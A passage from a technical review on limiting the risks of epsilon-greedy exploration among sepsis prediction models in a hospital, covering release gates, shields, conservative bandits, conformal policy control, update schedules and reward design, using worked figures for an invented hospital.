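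The drift score is the share of 34 clinical features whose distribution has changed significantly in the newest data.

A separate alarm covers the version already in use. It goes off if that version falls below a safety floor on the newest data or does clearly worse on that data than on the test set, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. Because the alarm is independent of the release decision, the system can reject a new version and raise the alarm about the old one at the same time. A hospital running epsilon-greedy would then have to stop the random draw and return to standard care.

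| Version | Newest data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0.926–0.933 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Same hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme distortion | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
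| 9 | Same hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted labels and features | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

Afdideh and colleagues designed the later batches to trigger particular results, so they test whether the rules work as written, which they didn't always do. Version 8's sensitivity was 0.026 below the first version's 0.723, which should have sent it to clinical review, but the software approved it. Version 7 had gone to review with a slightly higher sensitivity. The rules also do nothing when the drift score is between 0.70 and 0.90, so a batch in which 80% of features had changed would cause less concern than one in which 40% had. Version 9 passed with more than twice the false-alert rate of version 0 because its specificity was still far above 0.60. At the invented hospital, that increase would mean about 1,460 more false alerts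 a year.

The test used point estimates, which Afdideh and colleagues consider appropriate for 4,067 patients. They recommend confidence limits for samples below about 500. But sensitivity depends only on the patients with sepsis, and if the test set has the same share of them as the first training set (8.8%), it has about 357. The lower confidence limit for version 8 is then about 0.65, which is at the floor for rejection.

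A stricter gate would suit exploration better. It would let only fully approved models into the draw and keep any model with a conditional approval or a pending review in shadow mode. In a second test, on brain tumour scans, Afdideh and colleagues switched off the two intermediate decisions. They also rejected any version that did worse than the last release, even if it was above the floor, a rule that would have stopped version 8.

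None of this shows that the sepsis model could give early warning, because its features covered each patient's whole stay in intensive care, including the time after sepsis began.

### Patients to leave out of the draw

Some patients have no time to recover from a model's mistake. About 100 of the hospital's 1,000 septic patients a year are in shock, and even with three good candidates, exploration would give about seven of them a model other than the leader. The hospital can exclude patients in shock from the draw and always use the leader. The software should identify them from blood pressure, lactate and similar measurements, not from the candidates' own scores. It also has to keep checking, because a patient who was stable at the time of the draw may go into shock later. The software should then switch that patient to the leader and keep using it.

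Whether staff can undo the result of an error matters too. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an exploratory movement that perforates tissue. In sepsis care, an unnecessary blood culture does little lasting damage, but a long delay in antibiotics can make a patient lose a kidney. If a score can automatically trigger or cancel a treatment order, exploration shouldn't control that score.

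The hospital could also limit exploration to wards where someone checks every patient for sepsis at set times, with or without an alert. If half of all encounters qualified, exploration would add about 2 missed cases a year instead of 4, and each alternative would score 333 encounters instead of 667.

If the random draw excludes patients in shock, a second model could overtake the leader based only on results from stable patients. It would then start scoring patients in shock, on whom the policy has never tried it. The hospital therefore needs a separate leader for the excluded patients, and it should change that leader only on evidence from shadow mode.

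### Barring unsafe choices

A model can be acceptable in general and still be a bad choice for one patient. If a model relies on lactate and nobody has measured the patient's lactate, the software shouldn't be able to randomly select that model.

The safe epsilon-greedy algorithm in *Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) checks actions against written rules such as "if a car is close and directly above, don't move up". In the variant called guided exploration, the random draw can pick only actions that break no rule. Full guidance also checks the action with the highest estimated value and replaces it with a random safe one if it breaks a rule.

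They tested both variants on five simple video games. The table compares the highest reward each variant reached in training with that of the same learning system using ordinary epsilon-greedy.

| Game | Ordinary epsilon-greedy | Guided exploration | Full guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
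| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

Deaths and collisions fell in every game, but not to zero, because the rules covered only the next step. In Ms. Pac-Man, a series of individually safe moves can still leave the agent trapped. Nikonova and colleagues also chose games in which an agent has to stay safe to score well, so the gains in reward may not carry over to problems where safety and reward conflict.

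In Crossroad, an agent trained with a penalty for collisions did no better than the rule-based agents, or even than an ordinary agent without a penalty. More importantly for a hospital, an agent that learns from penalties has to cause a collision before it can learn to avoid one.

The algorithm would need two changes for use on a ward. When every action breaks a rule, it draws from all of them, whereas a hospital should fall back on standard care. Under full guidance, it also gives a random model to every patient for whom the rules exclude the leading model, so more than ε of all decisions become random. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a better alternative, which is to choose the best action that the rules still allow.

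The number of missed cases also depends on how the policy reassigns a barred model's share of the draw. *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (2026) proposes software that moves patients between wards and can't, for example, send a severely ill patient to a ward without resuscitation equipment. The software sets the probability of each barred move to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. If the sepsis policy removed its two weakest models in this way, the leader would score 95.8% of patients and each alternative 2.1%, and exploration would add 2.5 missed cases a year. Under safe epsilon-greedy, which redraws among the three allowed models, exploration would add 4.

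The patient-flow software also bars moves that do not appear in its source of clinical records. This safeguard is weaker because past practice may include bad decisions and leave out good ones.

### Shielding

A filter of this kind is called a shield. It checks each action just before the system carries it out and blocks the unsafe ones. Shahid and colleagues explain that shields give hard guarantees in theory, but a safe set fixed in advance can be too restrictive. Adaptive shields reduce this problem by revising what they allow as data come in.

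A guarantee requires knowing what each action will do. That may be realistic for a robot arm near an artery, but the effect of a missing sepsis alert depends on what a nurse does next. A hospital can therefore write sensible rules but can't prove that they are sufficient. Learning the rules from data is also risky. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shields based on point estimates of probabilities can let unsafe actions through. Judging a candidate by its point estimate has the same weakness. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a few violations remained in a simple grid world even with risk limits of 1% and 0.1%.

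If the draw picks one model and a shield substitutes another, the policy should credit the reward to the substitute, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises for shielded systems in general. The recorded assignment probability must also account for the shield's effect.

There is very little clinical experience with such restrictions. Shahid and colleagues found explicit safety constraints, formal verification and evaluation aligned with regulations in fewer than 3% of applied studies. They found no report of a surgical robot using reinforcement learning to operate autonomously on a living patient.

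### Constraints in a simulated therapy app

Rim (2026), in *SAFE_DTx*, designed a similar filter for apps that deliver therapy. One module predicts how a patient will respond to each possible exercise. A planner removes every option that breaks clinicians' rules, then chooses the best remaining one. If the prediction is too uncertain, the app uses the lowest-risk option and flags the patient for a clinician. If a patient reports suicidal thoughts, the app may only call for human help.

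In a simulation of 100 virtual patients with depression over 56 days, the constrained policy had no unsafe days. An unconstrained policy had 51.7%, and a fixed schedule had 21.9%. (The text calls the fixed schedule safe, which doesn't match that figure.)

The constrained policy also had the highest engagement rate, 88.8%, against 72.6% for the fixed schedule. But judging by the counts behind these rates, its patients completed 1,146 sessions, compared with 2,034 under the fixed schedule, apparently because the app offered far fewer. In this simulator, overly frequent sessions can cause a sharp drop in mood, so the policy may have been safer partly because it offered less treatment. Rim describes the results as strictly illustrative and says that the framework does not mathematically guarantee safety.

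### One draw per stay

The software should draw once, when the patient is admitted, and keep the same model until she goes home, unless she meets an exclusion rule. With three candidates, about 6.7% of patients would then get a model other than the leader. If the software drew hourly, nearly every patient with a long stay would get one at some point. A single draw also prevents the false trends that switching models can create and lets the hospital link each outcome to one model.

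The random draw can also assign a model to a larger unit. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* includes a trial in Thailand that randomised clusters instead of individual patients. In the group with a machine-learning alert, 68% of septic patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. For exploration, drawing a model for each cluster has the same advantages and drawbacks as drawing one for each ward.

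When a patient gets only one draw, no later draw can correct a missed case, so the patient needs another source of warning.

### Keeping the baseline alert on

The most direct protection is to run the baseline model on every patient and show its alerts whichever model the draw picks. If the baseline is the current leader, with a sensitivity of 0.85, no patient loses an alert that the leader would have given, so the 4 extra missed cases are avoided. The other model may also catch cases that the baseline misses.

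Having two active models for a patient leads to more false alerts. If each model raises false alerts for 10% of patients without sepsis, and their errors are independent, a patient without sepsis has a 19% chance of a false alert when both are active. About 1,270 patients without sepsis have two active models each year, so the hospital would get about 114 more false alerts on top of its usual 1,900. Among all patients with two active models, the share of alerted patients who have sepsis would fall from 31% to 21%.

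A 6% increase across the hospital seems acceptable if it removes the extra missed cases, especially if the software merges simultaneous alerts into one message. It would be harder to accept on a ward where staff already ignore alerts. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* describes a system that suppresses some alarms to reduce alert fatigue, and exploration would counteract that.

If an alternative overtakes the baseline, almost every patient would have two active models, and false alerts would nearly double, to about 3,550 a year. The hospital should then either approve the alternative as its new baseline or go back to the old one. The baseline itself also has to meet the entry standard. If only 12% of its alerts are correct, keeping it on will mostly add false alerts.

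The parallel alert also limits what the hospital can learn from exploration. If the drawn model misses a patient and the baseline catches her, she gets treatment, and her outcome doesn't show what would have happened under the drawn model alone. The hospital can still learn how staff respond to the new model's alerts and whether a second alert helps. It would need a fixed trial to measure the effect of replacing one model with the other.

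### What to tell clinicians

Before the policy starts, staff should know that the software sometimes assigns a model at random, which patients it can include, and whether the baseline alert stays on. The screen should name the model behind each score and show that model's sensitivity and false-alert rate. It should also show a note that the absence of an alert doesn't rule out sepsis. All candidate models should use the same risk scale.

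Labeling an alert "experimental model" may bias the comparison, because doctors may wait for confirmation and start antibiotics later, making the model look less useful than it is. Hiding the label is still worse for the patient, because her doctor then can't allow for the possibility that the alert came from a weaker model. No study seems to have tested what to display when the model differs from patient to patient, so the hospital should first test its screens on staff with simulated cases.

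### What these restrictions can miss

Rules work only against hazards that somebody has thought of. Suppose the laboratory changes the units in which it reports lactate after every candidate model has passed the entry test. A model that processes the new numbers as old units could give badly wrong scores without breaking any rule.

The rules can also be wrong, or the software may not follow them. The approval of version 8 in AEGIS is an example that is easy to overlook in the table of results. The hospital can test its rules with invented patients whose values fall on, just above and just below every threshold, to confirm that the software does what the protocol requires.

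An entry standard also can't detect a weakness that nobody has measured. For example, a candidate might miss all septic patients with a rare blood disorder, who make up 30 of the 1,000 septic patients, but catch 82.5% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity would be 0.80, so it would pass. If nobody had listed the disorder as an important group, those patients would remain in the draw. Exploration would be unlikely to reveal the fault soon, because the candidate would score only about one septic patient with the disorder each year.

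## Building a performance limit into the algorithm

An entry standard controls which models the random draw can pick, but it doesn't limit the total loss if one of them turns out worse than expected. Some algorithms therefore explore only while their estimated results stay within a stated margin of a trusted baseline. These methods differ in whom they protect, and the oldest protects only the average result over a long run of patients.

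### Earning credit with the baseline

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce the idea with a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Applied to a hospital, their rule is that for every number of patients t:

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

Here μ(s) is the true average reward of the model that scored patient s, μ₀ is the baseline's average reward, and α is the fraction of reward the hospital is prepared to lose. The policy's credit is the left side minus the right side. Each baseline decision adds αμ₀ to it. Each decision by another model changes it by that model's average reward minus (1 − α)μ₀, so a model much worse than the baseline reduces the credit.

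The policy can't see the true averages, so the algorithm, Conservative UCB, works with cautious estimates. For each patient:

1. It proposes a model by the upper-confidence-bound method.
2. It calculates a lower confidence limit on the average reward of every model. For an untried model, this limit is 0.
3. It adds up the limits for all past decisions and the proposed one, and subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t.
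4. If the result is 0 or more, it uses the proposed model. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

Suppose the invented hospital runs this check on its septic patients, with a reward of 1 for a caught case and 0 for a missed one. The baseline is the leading model, so μ₀ = 0.85, and α is 0.05. Each baseline decision adds 0.0425 to the safety margin, and the check subtracts 0.8075 for each patient who gets an untried model. The hospital therefore needs 19 baseline decisions for each patient who gets an untried model.

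That exchange rate holds until a model's lower confidence limit rises above 0. With four alternatives, a 95% guarantee and the simplest confidence limits that Wu and colleagues offer, a model that catches 80% of its cases has to score 51 septic patients to reach that point. Until then, the check lets at most 5% of septic patients get an alternative, compared with 8% under plain epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. If the four alternatives still share these patients equally, the extra missed cases fall from 13.4 a year to about 8.4.

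The limit itself is much looser than that. A 5% loss on 850 caught cases would be 42.5 extra missed cases a year, while plain epsilon-greedy loses only 1.6% on average. To limit exploration to about 4 extra missed cases a year, a hospital needs an α of about 0.5%.

### What the limit costs

A stricter limit slows learning. Without the check, regret after n decisions grows roughly as √(nK), where K is the number of alternatives. The check adds a term proportional to K/(αμ₀), up to logarithmic factors, so reducing α from 5% to 0.5% makes this term ten times as large. The term is the reward lost by using the baseline when a better model was available, and it disappears if the baseline is the best model. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a penalty of about this size in the worst case.

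They compare this with a simpler plan, which uses only the baseline until it has built up enough margin above the performance limit to cover the worst plausible losses from all later exploration. The simpler plan multiplies the regret, while the first method adds to it.

In the simulations, the baseline had an average reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three had 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the same algorithm without a limit. Giving the algorithm the baseline's average in advance, instead of having it estimate the average, made little difference. A competing method had low regret but broke the limit in the early rounds, because it was designed to meet the limit only by the end. In a clinic, patients who arrive early would then, as a group, do worse than the limit allows.

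*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the rule to problems where the best choice depends on the features of each case, and notes that an organisation usually has plenty of past data from which to estimate its baseline. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes the general pattern, in which the algorithm takes the proposed action if it passes the check and otherwise follows the baseline.

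### Fifty-two missed patients in a row

The guarantee in *Conservative Bandits* covers the running total but not any individual patient. The probability that it holds throughout the run is at least 1 − δ, and the hospital chooses δ.

After 1,000 baseline decisions, the hospital has 1,000 × 0.0425 = 42.5 units of credit. Each patient with zero reward uses 0.8075 units, so the credit covers 42.5/0.8075 = 52.6 such patients. The policy could therefore miss 52 septic patients in a row, about 44 of whom the baseline would have caught, and stay within its limit.

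Random exploration alone is very unlikely to produce such a run. It could happen if the policy began to favor a new option with an undetected fault, particularly if results are slow. The hospital sees 52 septic patients in about 19 days, so if the reward depends on survival at 30 days, the policy could assign all 52 before it had a result for any survivor.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) recommends this family of methods for tasks that can't tolerate losses beyond the baseline, and names health care as an example. That is right for a hospital's annual total but misleading for individual patients, because one patient's good result can offset another's bad one.

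The hospital can reduce this problem by capping the credit. Without a cap, five years of baseline care would build up enough credit to allow 263 consecutive misses. If the balance can never exceed 1, the policy can have only one patient with zero reward before it has to earn more. The original limit still holds, because the capped balance is never higher than the uncapped one, but the policy learns more slowly.

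### A limit for each patient

In *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) set a separate limit for each episode, which in medicine means one patient's course of treatment. Their method is for a series of decisions, such as how much fluid and how much of a drug to give every few hours.

For each decision, the algorithm compares the expected total future reward in two cases: the baseline policy makes this decision and all later ones, or the algorithm takes the proposed action now and the baseline makes all later decisions. If the proposed action has the lower total, the algorithm adds the difference to the patient's deficit. Otherwise, the deficit stays the same, so a good decision can't offset an earlier bad one. The deficit must never exceed a fixed budget, η.

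The algorithm explores until its cautious estimate of the deficit passes η/2, then uses the baseline for the rest of the episode. The other half of η allows for the last exploratory action. The algorithm also recalculates the baseline after every patient, using all the data so far, so if a treatment has proved better than the original standard, that treatment becomes the baseline for later patients.

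If exploration always starts at admission and stops when the budget runs out, the algorithm learns nothing about conditions that only appear late in a stay. Xu and colleagues solve this by continuing the exploration in another patient. The algorithm records the first patient's condition when exploration stopped, follows the baseline for the next patient until she reaches the same condition, and then resumes exploring. Together, several partial explorations give the same information as one complete exploration.

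The algorithm was tested in two simulations. The sepsis simulator was built from MIMIC-III, a database of US intensive-care records, and the algorithm chose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned about as fast as two comparison methods and broke the per-patient limit much less often. One of those methods had a limit on average performance, which supports the argument that an average limit doesn't protect individuals. But the new algorithm kept within its limit only "most of the time", and results were averaged over as few as four trials.

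The HIV simulation included epsilon-greedy learning as a comparison. The table gives the highest return that each method reached over 1,000 simulated episodes.

| Method | Highest return (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| Per-patient limit, budget 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Per-patient limit, budget 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
| Per-patient limit, budget 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Conservative learning without exploration | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
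| Epsilon-greedy | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

The limit lowered reward only slightly and greatly reduced violations compared with ordinary Q-learning. Xu and colleagues also claim their method outperforms conservative learning without exploration, but it did slightly worse with a budget of 60. The highest return is an odd measure for a safety method because it reflects the best results, not the worst.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no patient's expected loss exceeds η at any step. It concerns expected loss, so a patient can still die after a decision that looked only slightly worse than the baseline. It also depends on two demanding assumptions:

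- Any condition can lead to any other within half an episode on average, whatever the treatment. A patient who has lost a kidney doesn't get it back, and one who has died has no further conditions.
- No single action costs more than η/2. This rules out the case that matters most in an emergency, where one wrong decision does most of the harm.

Under the second assumption, with one draw per stay, the method adds little for the sepsis models. The weakest model's sensitivity is 0.40 below the leader's, so η would have to be at least 0.80, and no single draw could reach that limit. If only the models at 0.80 and 0.78 remain as alternatives, η can fall to 0.14, but only because the entry standard has already excluded the weaker models.

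### Separate models of benefit and harm

A single reward lets benefit hide harm. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* keeps them apart until the last step of each assignment. The setting is a trial that compares several doses of a drug with placebo:

1. The first patients get a dose or placebo at random with equal probability.
2. The algorithm fits one statistical model of efficacy and another of safety, both of which use the patient's features.
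3. For the next patient, it draws plausible values from both models for every dose.
4. It combines them as w × efficacy + (1 − w) × safety, where w is a weight between 0 and 1.
5. It repeats the draws many times. The share of draws in which a dose comes out best becomes the probability that the patient gets that dose.
6. It raises any probability that is below a fixed minimum.

The simulations covered 1,000 trials of 200 patients each, with placebo and three doses, equal weights, and results that arrived ten patients late. Standard Thompson sampling, which used only efficacy data, gave many patients the high dose and did worse on safety than random assignment. The version with a safety model had the lowest safety regret of the three, about the same combined regret as standard Thompson sampling, and somewhat higher efficacy regret. It was also the best at identifying the most effective dose.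 Its results on data from the alopecia trial were consistent with the trial's own findings.

The choice of w can determine which dose scores best. In the main simulation, the high dose has an average benefit of 0.725 over placebo and a safety loss of 0.60, while the medium dose has a benefit of 0.475 and a loss of 0.10. With equal weights, the medium dose scores 0.19 and the high dose 0.06. Once w exceeds two thirds, the high dose scores higher on average. Calculation can't settle the choice of w, because it is a judgment about how much harm a given benefit is worth. The researchers note that cancer specialists may accept risks that dermatologists would not.

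Despite its name, the method doesn't cap harm. It guarantees that the confidence intervals for each dose's benefit remain valid however often the researchers look at the data, provided that the first look comes after enough patients. This holds even if the efficacy and safety models are wrong, but only if patients come from a stable population and take what the trial assigns. The minimum probability in step 6 supports the estimates of benefit by ensuring that every dose keeps getting patients, so even a dose the data have shown to be harmful will get them until somebody removes it.

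For sepsis models, the same structure could estimate missed cases and false alerts separately. The hospital could then see when a model leads because it accepts more of one to reduce the other.

### How far a new policy may depart from a safe one

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that the user already trusts and a new one that could earn more reward but whose risk is unknown. The method uses records from the trusted policy to calculate how closely the new one has to resemble it.

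For each action, the method divides the new policy's probability by the safe policy's and caps this ratio at a value β. The cap limits each action to β times its probability under the safe policy. The method then rescales the capped probabilities so that they add up to 1, which can lift an action's final probability above that limit. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the new policy.

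To choose β, the user first states a tolerance, such as a missed-case rate of 17%. The method then starts from the safest value:

1. It calculates the probabilities that this β would produce.
2. It reweights the safe policy's records to estimate the loss under those probabilities, as in importance sampling.
3. It adds one imaginary record with the worst possible loss, to allow for the patient it hasn't seen yet.
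4. If the estimate is within the tolerance, it tries a larger β. At the first failure it stops and uses the last value that passed.

The search has to run in this order because loss doesn't always rise or fall steadily with β. For an extreme example, suppose the old leader among the sepsis models has a sensitivity of 0.85, and the second model has improved from 0.80 to 0.90. The safe and new policies are both epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, but the safe policy keeps the old leader and the new policy has the improved model as leader.

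| Policy | Old leader | Improved model | Each of the other three | Missed cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe policy | 92% | 2% | 2% | 16.1% |
| β = 0.1 | 71% | 7% | 7% | 19.1% |
| β = 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 26.4% |
| New policy in full | 2% | 92% | 2% | 11.6% |

The new policy is better than the old one, but intermediate values of β send more patients to models that neither policy prefers. With a tolerance of 17%, the search would stop, even with perfect estimates, when the old leader had about 86% of patients and every other model had 3.5%. The weakest model would then score more patients than before, and the hospital would never reach the better policy. A plain mixture that gradually moves patients from the old policy to the new one would avoid this. The theory allows other control parameters if the probabilities change smoothly enough, though the guarantee may be weaker.

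Prinster and colleagues guarantee that the expected loss is at most the tolerance plus a term that grows with how much the chosen β would change if one record were different. They state that this guarantee holds on average over patients and possible sets of records, and is less informative about whether an action is safe for a particular patient.

The main assumptions are that the safe policy is within the tolerance, that the software can calculate both policies' probabilities, and that each policy gives every action some chance of being chosen. A hospital that has always used one model doesn't meet the last condition, so it has no records from which to estimate how other models would perform. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but in practice the method approximates them.

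None of the experiments involved treating patients:

- On a set of medical questions, a related procedure filtered claims from a language model's answers. It kept the share of false claims at or below every target while retaining at least as many true claims as the alternatives.
- On three tables of data, including one on the use of health services, an algorithm chose which records to learn from. The method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% target while prediction error fell, and sometimes the error was lower than without the constraint.
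- In a simulated search for useful biological sequences, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals became infeasible. A tolerance above 60% gave the best results because the search wasted fewer attempts.

An infeasible sequence wastes a test. The finding that some caution improves performance may not hold in a hospital, where a tolerance close to 60% would be unacceptable.

### A risk budget for model updates

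*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) is about a different decision, when to replace a model with a retrained version. More data usually help, but a new version can by chance be worse than the one it replaces. The method plans all the updates in advance and limits the expected number of harmful ones.

Suppose version 1 is in use, and versions 2 and 3 will be ready after six and twelve months. Past training runs suggest a 15% chance that version 2 is worse than version 1, and a 15% chance that version 3 is worse than version 2. The chance that version 3 is worse than version 1 is only 6%, because it will have had twice as much new data as version 2. Making both updates would count as 0.30 against the risk budget. If the budget is 0.10, the hospital has to skip version 2 and wait for version 3.

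When there are many versions, the method treats each possible schedule as a path through the update times. The researchers estimate each step's expected reward and probability of harm by retraining the model repeatedly on historical data. Dynamic programming, which builds the best long path from the best shorter ones, then finds the schedule with the highest reward within the budget.

Their analysis suggests that extra caution requires only a somewhat longer wait between updates. The best waiting time grows roughly with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of periods to the budget. With 60 periods, a tenfold cut in the budget, from 0.1 to 0.01, lengthens the main term of the waiting time by about 36%. Updates should come sooner when improvement is fast and steady, and later when it is noisy.

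Zhou, Li and Zhu tested the method on synthetic data and on the International Stroke Trial, which randomised 19,435 patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. They drew 500 artificial training histories from the stroke data and evaluated each version on a held-out fifth of the patients. Their schedules did at least as well as the alternatives at every budget. In the most favourable synthetic setting, with a budget of 0.01, the schedules achieved 82% of the gain from updating at every opportunity, compared with 53% for updates at fixed intervals.

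Some of that advantage follows from the design. All the methods used the same estimates of reward and risk, and a method that searches every schedule should rarely lose to one that searches only evenly spaced schedules. A harder test would check whether the planned schedule stays within its budget on new patients. The researchers say this would require allowing for uncertainty in the estimated risks.

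If those estimates are right, a budget of 0.1 also keeps the chance of even one harmful update to 10% or less. But the budget counts every harmful update equally, whether it lowers sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.849 or to 0.45. At the invented hospital, the first would add one missed case a year and the second 400. The method also assumes that patients come from the same population throughout, that new versions improve on average, and that the model in use doesn't affect the data used to train the next one. Sepsis alerts can break the last assumption by changing treatment and therefore outcomes.

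### Late outcomes

A performance limit based on patient outcomes can't take into account outcomes that haven't been recorded yet. If the outcome is measured at 30 days, the hypothetical hospital admits about 82 more septic patients before the first patient's result is complete.

The credit check can allow for delayed outcomes if the software counts every patient already assigned but calculates the lower limits only from confirmed outcomes. An untested model then keeps its value of 0, and the policy can't use the same credit twice while outcomes are pending. The check fails if outcomes go missing more often for patients who did badly, because the estimates will then be too high.

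The per-patient limit depends less on final outcomes, since the algorithm calculates the deficit in advance from earlier patients' data. The algorithm still needs up-to-date information on the patient's condition to determine when to return to the baseline. Conformal policy control can wait for complete records, but those records will be older and may no longer describe current patients. Scheduled updates don't wait for outcomes, but each new version has fewer complete cases to learn from.

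Of the five designs, only the risk-inclusive trial design included a delay in its main simulation. A delay of ten patients may last several weeks in a small trial, but at the invented hospital, ten septic patients arrive in less than four days.

### Drift

Wu and colleagues assume in their main theorem that every option's average reward stays fixed. They also offer a version that drops this assumption for every option except the baseline. It adds up the rewards received so far and permits a non-baseline choice only if the total would stay above the limit even if that choice earned 0. The limit therefore holds even if an alternative model suddenly gets worse, but the regret penalty grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α. This version also requires the baseline to earn the same reward every time, which isn't true of a model that catches some patients and misses others.

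A limit set relative to a baseline can also be too low when the baseline changes. If a change in laboratory units reduces the baseline's sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.50, the limit falls with it, and a policy that misses half of all septic patients still complies. If the baseline instead improves to 0.92 but the software continues to use 0.85, the limit stays at 0.8075, which is 12% below the baseline's new sensitivity. The hospital needs an absolute minimum as well as a relative one, and it has to keep measuring the baseline.

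Drift affects the other methods because they rely on past data. The per-patient limit uses estimates of how patients respond to treatment, and these go out of date. Prinster and colleagues say their method may need recalibration when the population changes. An update schedule based on last year's training runs may delay the next update just when the model most needs retraining.

### A badly chosen reward

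A performance limit protects only what the reward measures. Suppose the hospital applies the credit check to all encounters and gives a reward of 1 for any correct call. If the baseline has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-alert rate of 10%, its average reward is 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.8975. As before, a model that never raises an alert averages 0.95. It therefore passes the check with any α and earns new credit with every patient, even though it misses every case of sepsis.

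Conformal policy control would have the same problem if its loss were the share of wrong calls, and the update schedule would count a switch to the silent model as an improvement. Estimating benefit and harm separately would reveal the problem if one of the estimates measures missed cases.

Averages can mislead even when the reward is sensible. Aboutalebi, Precup and Schuster (2019), in *Learning Modular Safe Policies in the Bandit Setting*, argue that the average is sensitive to outliers in small trials and ignores how much patients' responses vary. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for variance, but this penalizes unusually good results as well as unusually bad ones. Another is to use conditional value at risk, which averages only a chosen share of results, starting from the worst. Their algorithm accepts either of these measures or others, so the hospital can choose how to define safety.

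These measures need a reward that records severity. With only 0 and 1, the variance and the average of the worst results depend entirely on the success rate, so they add no information. Suppose instead that a caught case scores 1, a missed case in which the patient recovers scores 0.5, and a missed case in which she dies scores 0. For every 100 septic patients:

| | Caught | Missed, recovered | Missed, died | Average reward | Average of the worst 5 |
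| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model B | 80 | 19 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.900 | 0 |

Epsilon-greedy with the average reward would give the highest rank to C, which has five times as many deaths among missed patients. B ranks highest on the average of the worst five, but with so few deaths, the hospital would need many patients to estimate that measure reliably. The algorithm that Aboutalebi and colleagues propose also does not cap harm during learning. After t patients, it will have tried every option at least about log t times, including options that do badly on the chosen measure.

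### Which methods fit around epsilon-greedy

| Method | What it limits or guarantees | For whom | With what probability | Main assumptions | Use with epsilon-greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative bandits | Total expected reward stays at or above (1 − α) times the baseline's | All patients so far, taken together | At least 1 − δ for the whole run | Stable average rewards, a baseline that the hospital knows or can estimate | Wraps around it |
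| Uniformly conservative exploration | Expected loss stays within η | Each episode | At least 1 − δ for the whole run | Patients can move between all conditions, no single action costs more than η/2 | A simple version wraps around it |
| Risk-inclusive Thompson sampling | Valid intervals for each dose's benefit, no cap on harm | The average trial patient | A chosen level such as 95%, approximately, in large samples | Stable population, adherence, enough patients on every dose | Replaces it |
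| Conformal policy control | Expected loss stays near a chosen tolerance | The average patient | None stated, because the limit is on an average | Safe starting policy, known probabilities, stable population | Wraps around it |
| Safe meta-policy design | Expected number of harmful updates stays within a budget | Each planned series of updates | The chance of any harmful update is no higher than the budget | Accurate risk estimates, no drift, deployment doesn't affect training data | Works outside it, on model versions |

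The credit check is the easiest to add. Epsilon-greedy proposes a model, and the software uses it only if the check passes. The check has to cover every choice other than the baseline, including a model newly ranked best, because a top-ranked model with a hidden fault affects far more patients than one picked at random. The safety limit holds whichever algorithm proposes the model, but the regret bounds depend on the algorithm and don't hold for a fixed ε, which makes regret grow linearly.

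A per-patient budget can work in the same way if the software makes several draws during a stay. The software lets epsilon-greedy choose until the estimated deficit passes η/2, then keeps the patient on the baseline. The policy may learn little about the end of a stay unless the software also uses the method for resuming exploration in later patients. As in the example above, conformal policy control can treat the epsilon-greedy policy already in use as the safe policy and a revised version as the new one, preferably with a plain mixture of the two.

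As with a shield, the recorded assignment probabilities have to reflect these checks. When the credit check blocks every alternative for a patient, each has probability 0, and importance sampling can't use that patient's data to evaluate the alternatives.

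## Monitoring, stopping and the record of trials on people

Researchers have tested the performance limits described above mainly in simulation. Epsilon-greedy has run on thousands of people, but it was choosing between messages about walking rather than between clinical models.

### PEARL

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports on the PEARL trial, which enrolled 13,463 adult Fitbit users in the United States in 2024. For 60 days, one group got no messages, and three groups got one message a day encouraging them to be more active. Each message had one of six themes, such as planning or perceived benefit, and arrived at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., which gave 12 options. The software chose among them at random for one group, by fixed rules based on a survey taken at the start for another, and with a contextual epsilon-greedy policy for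 the third.

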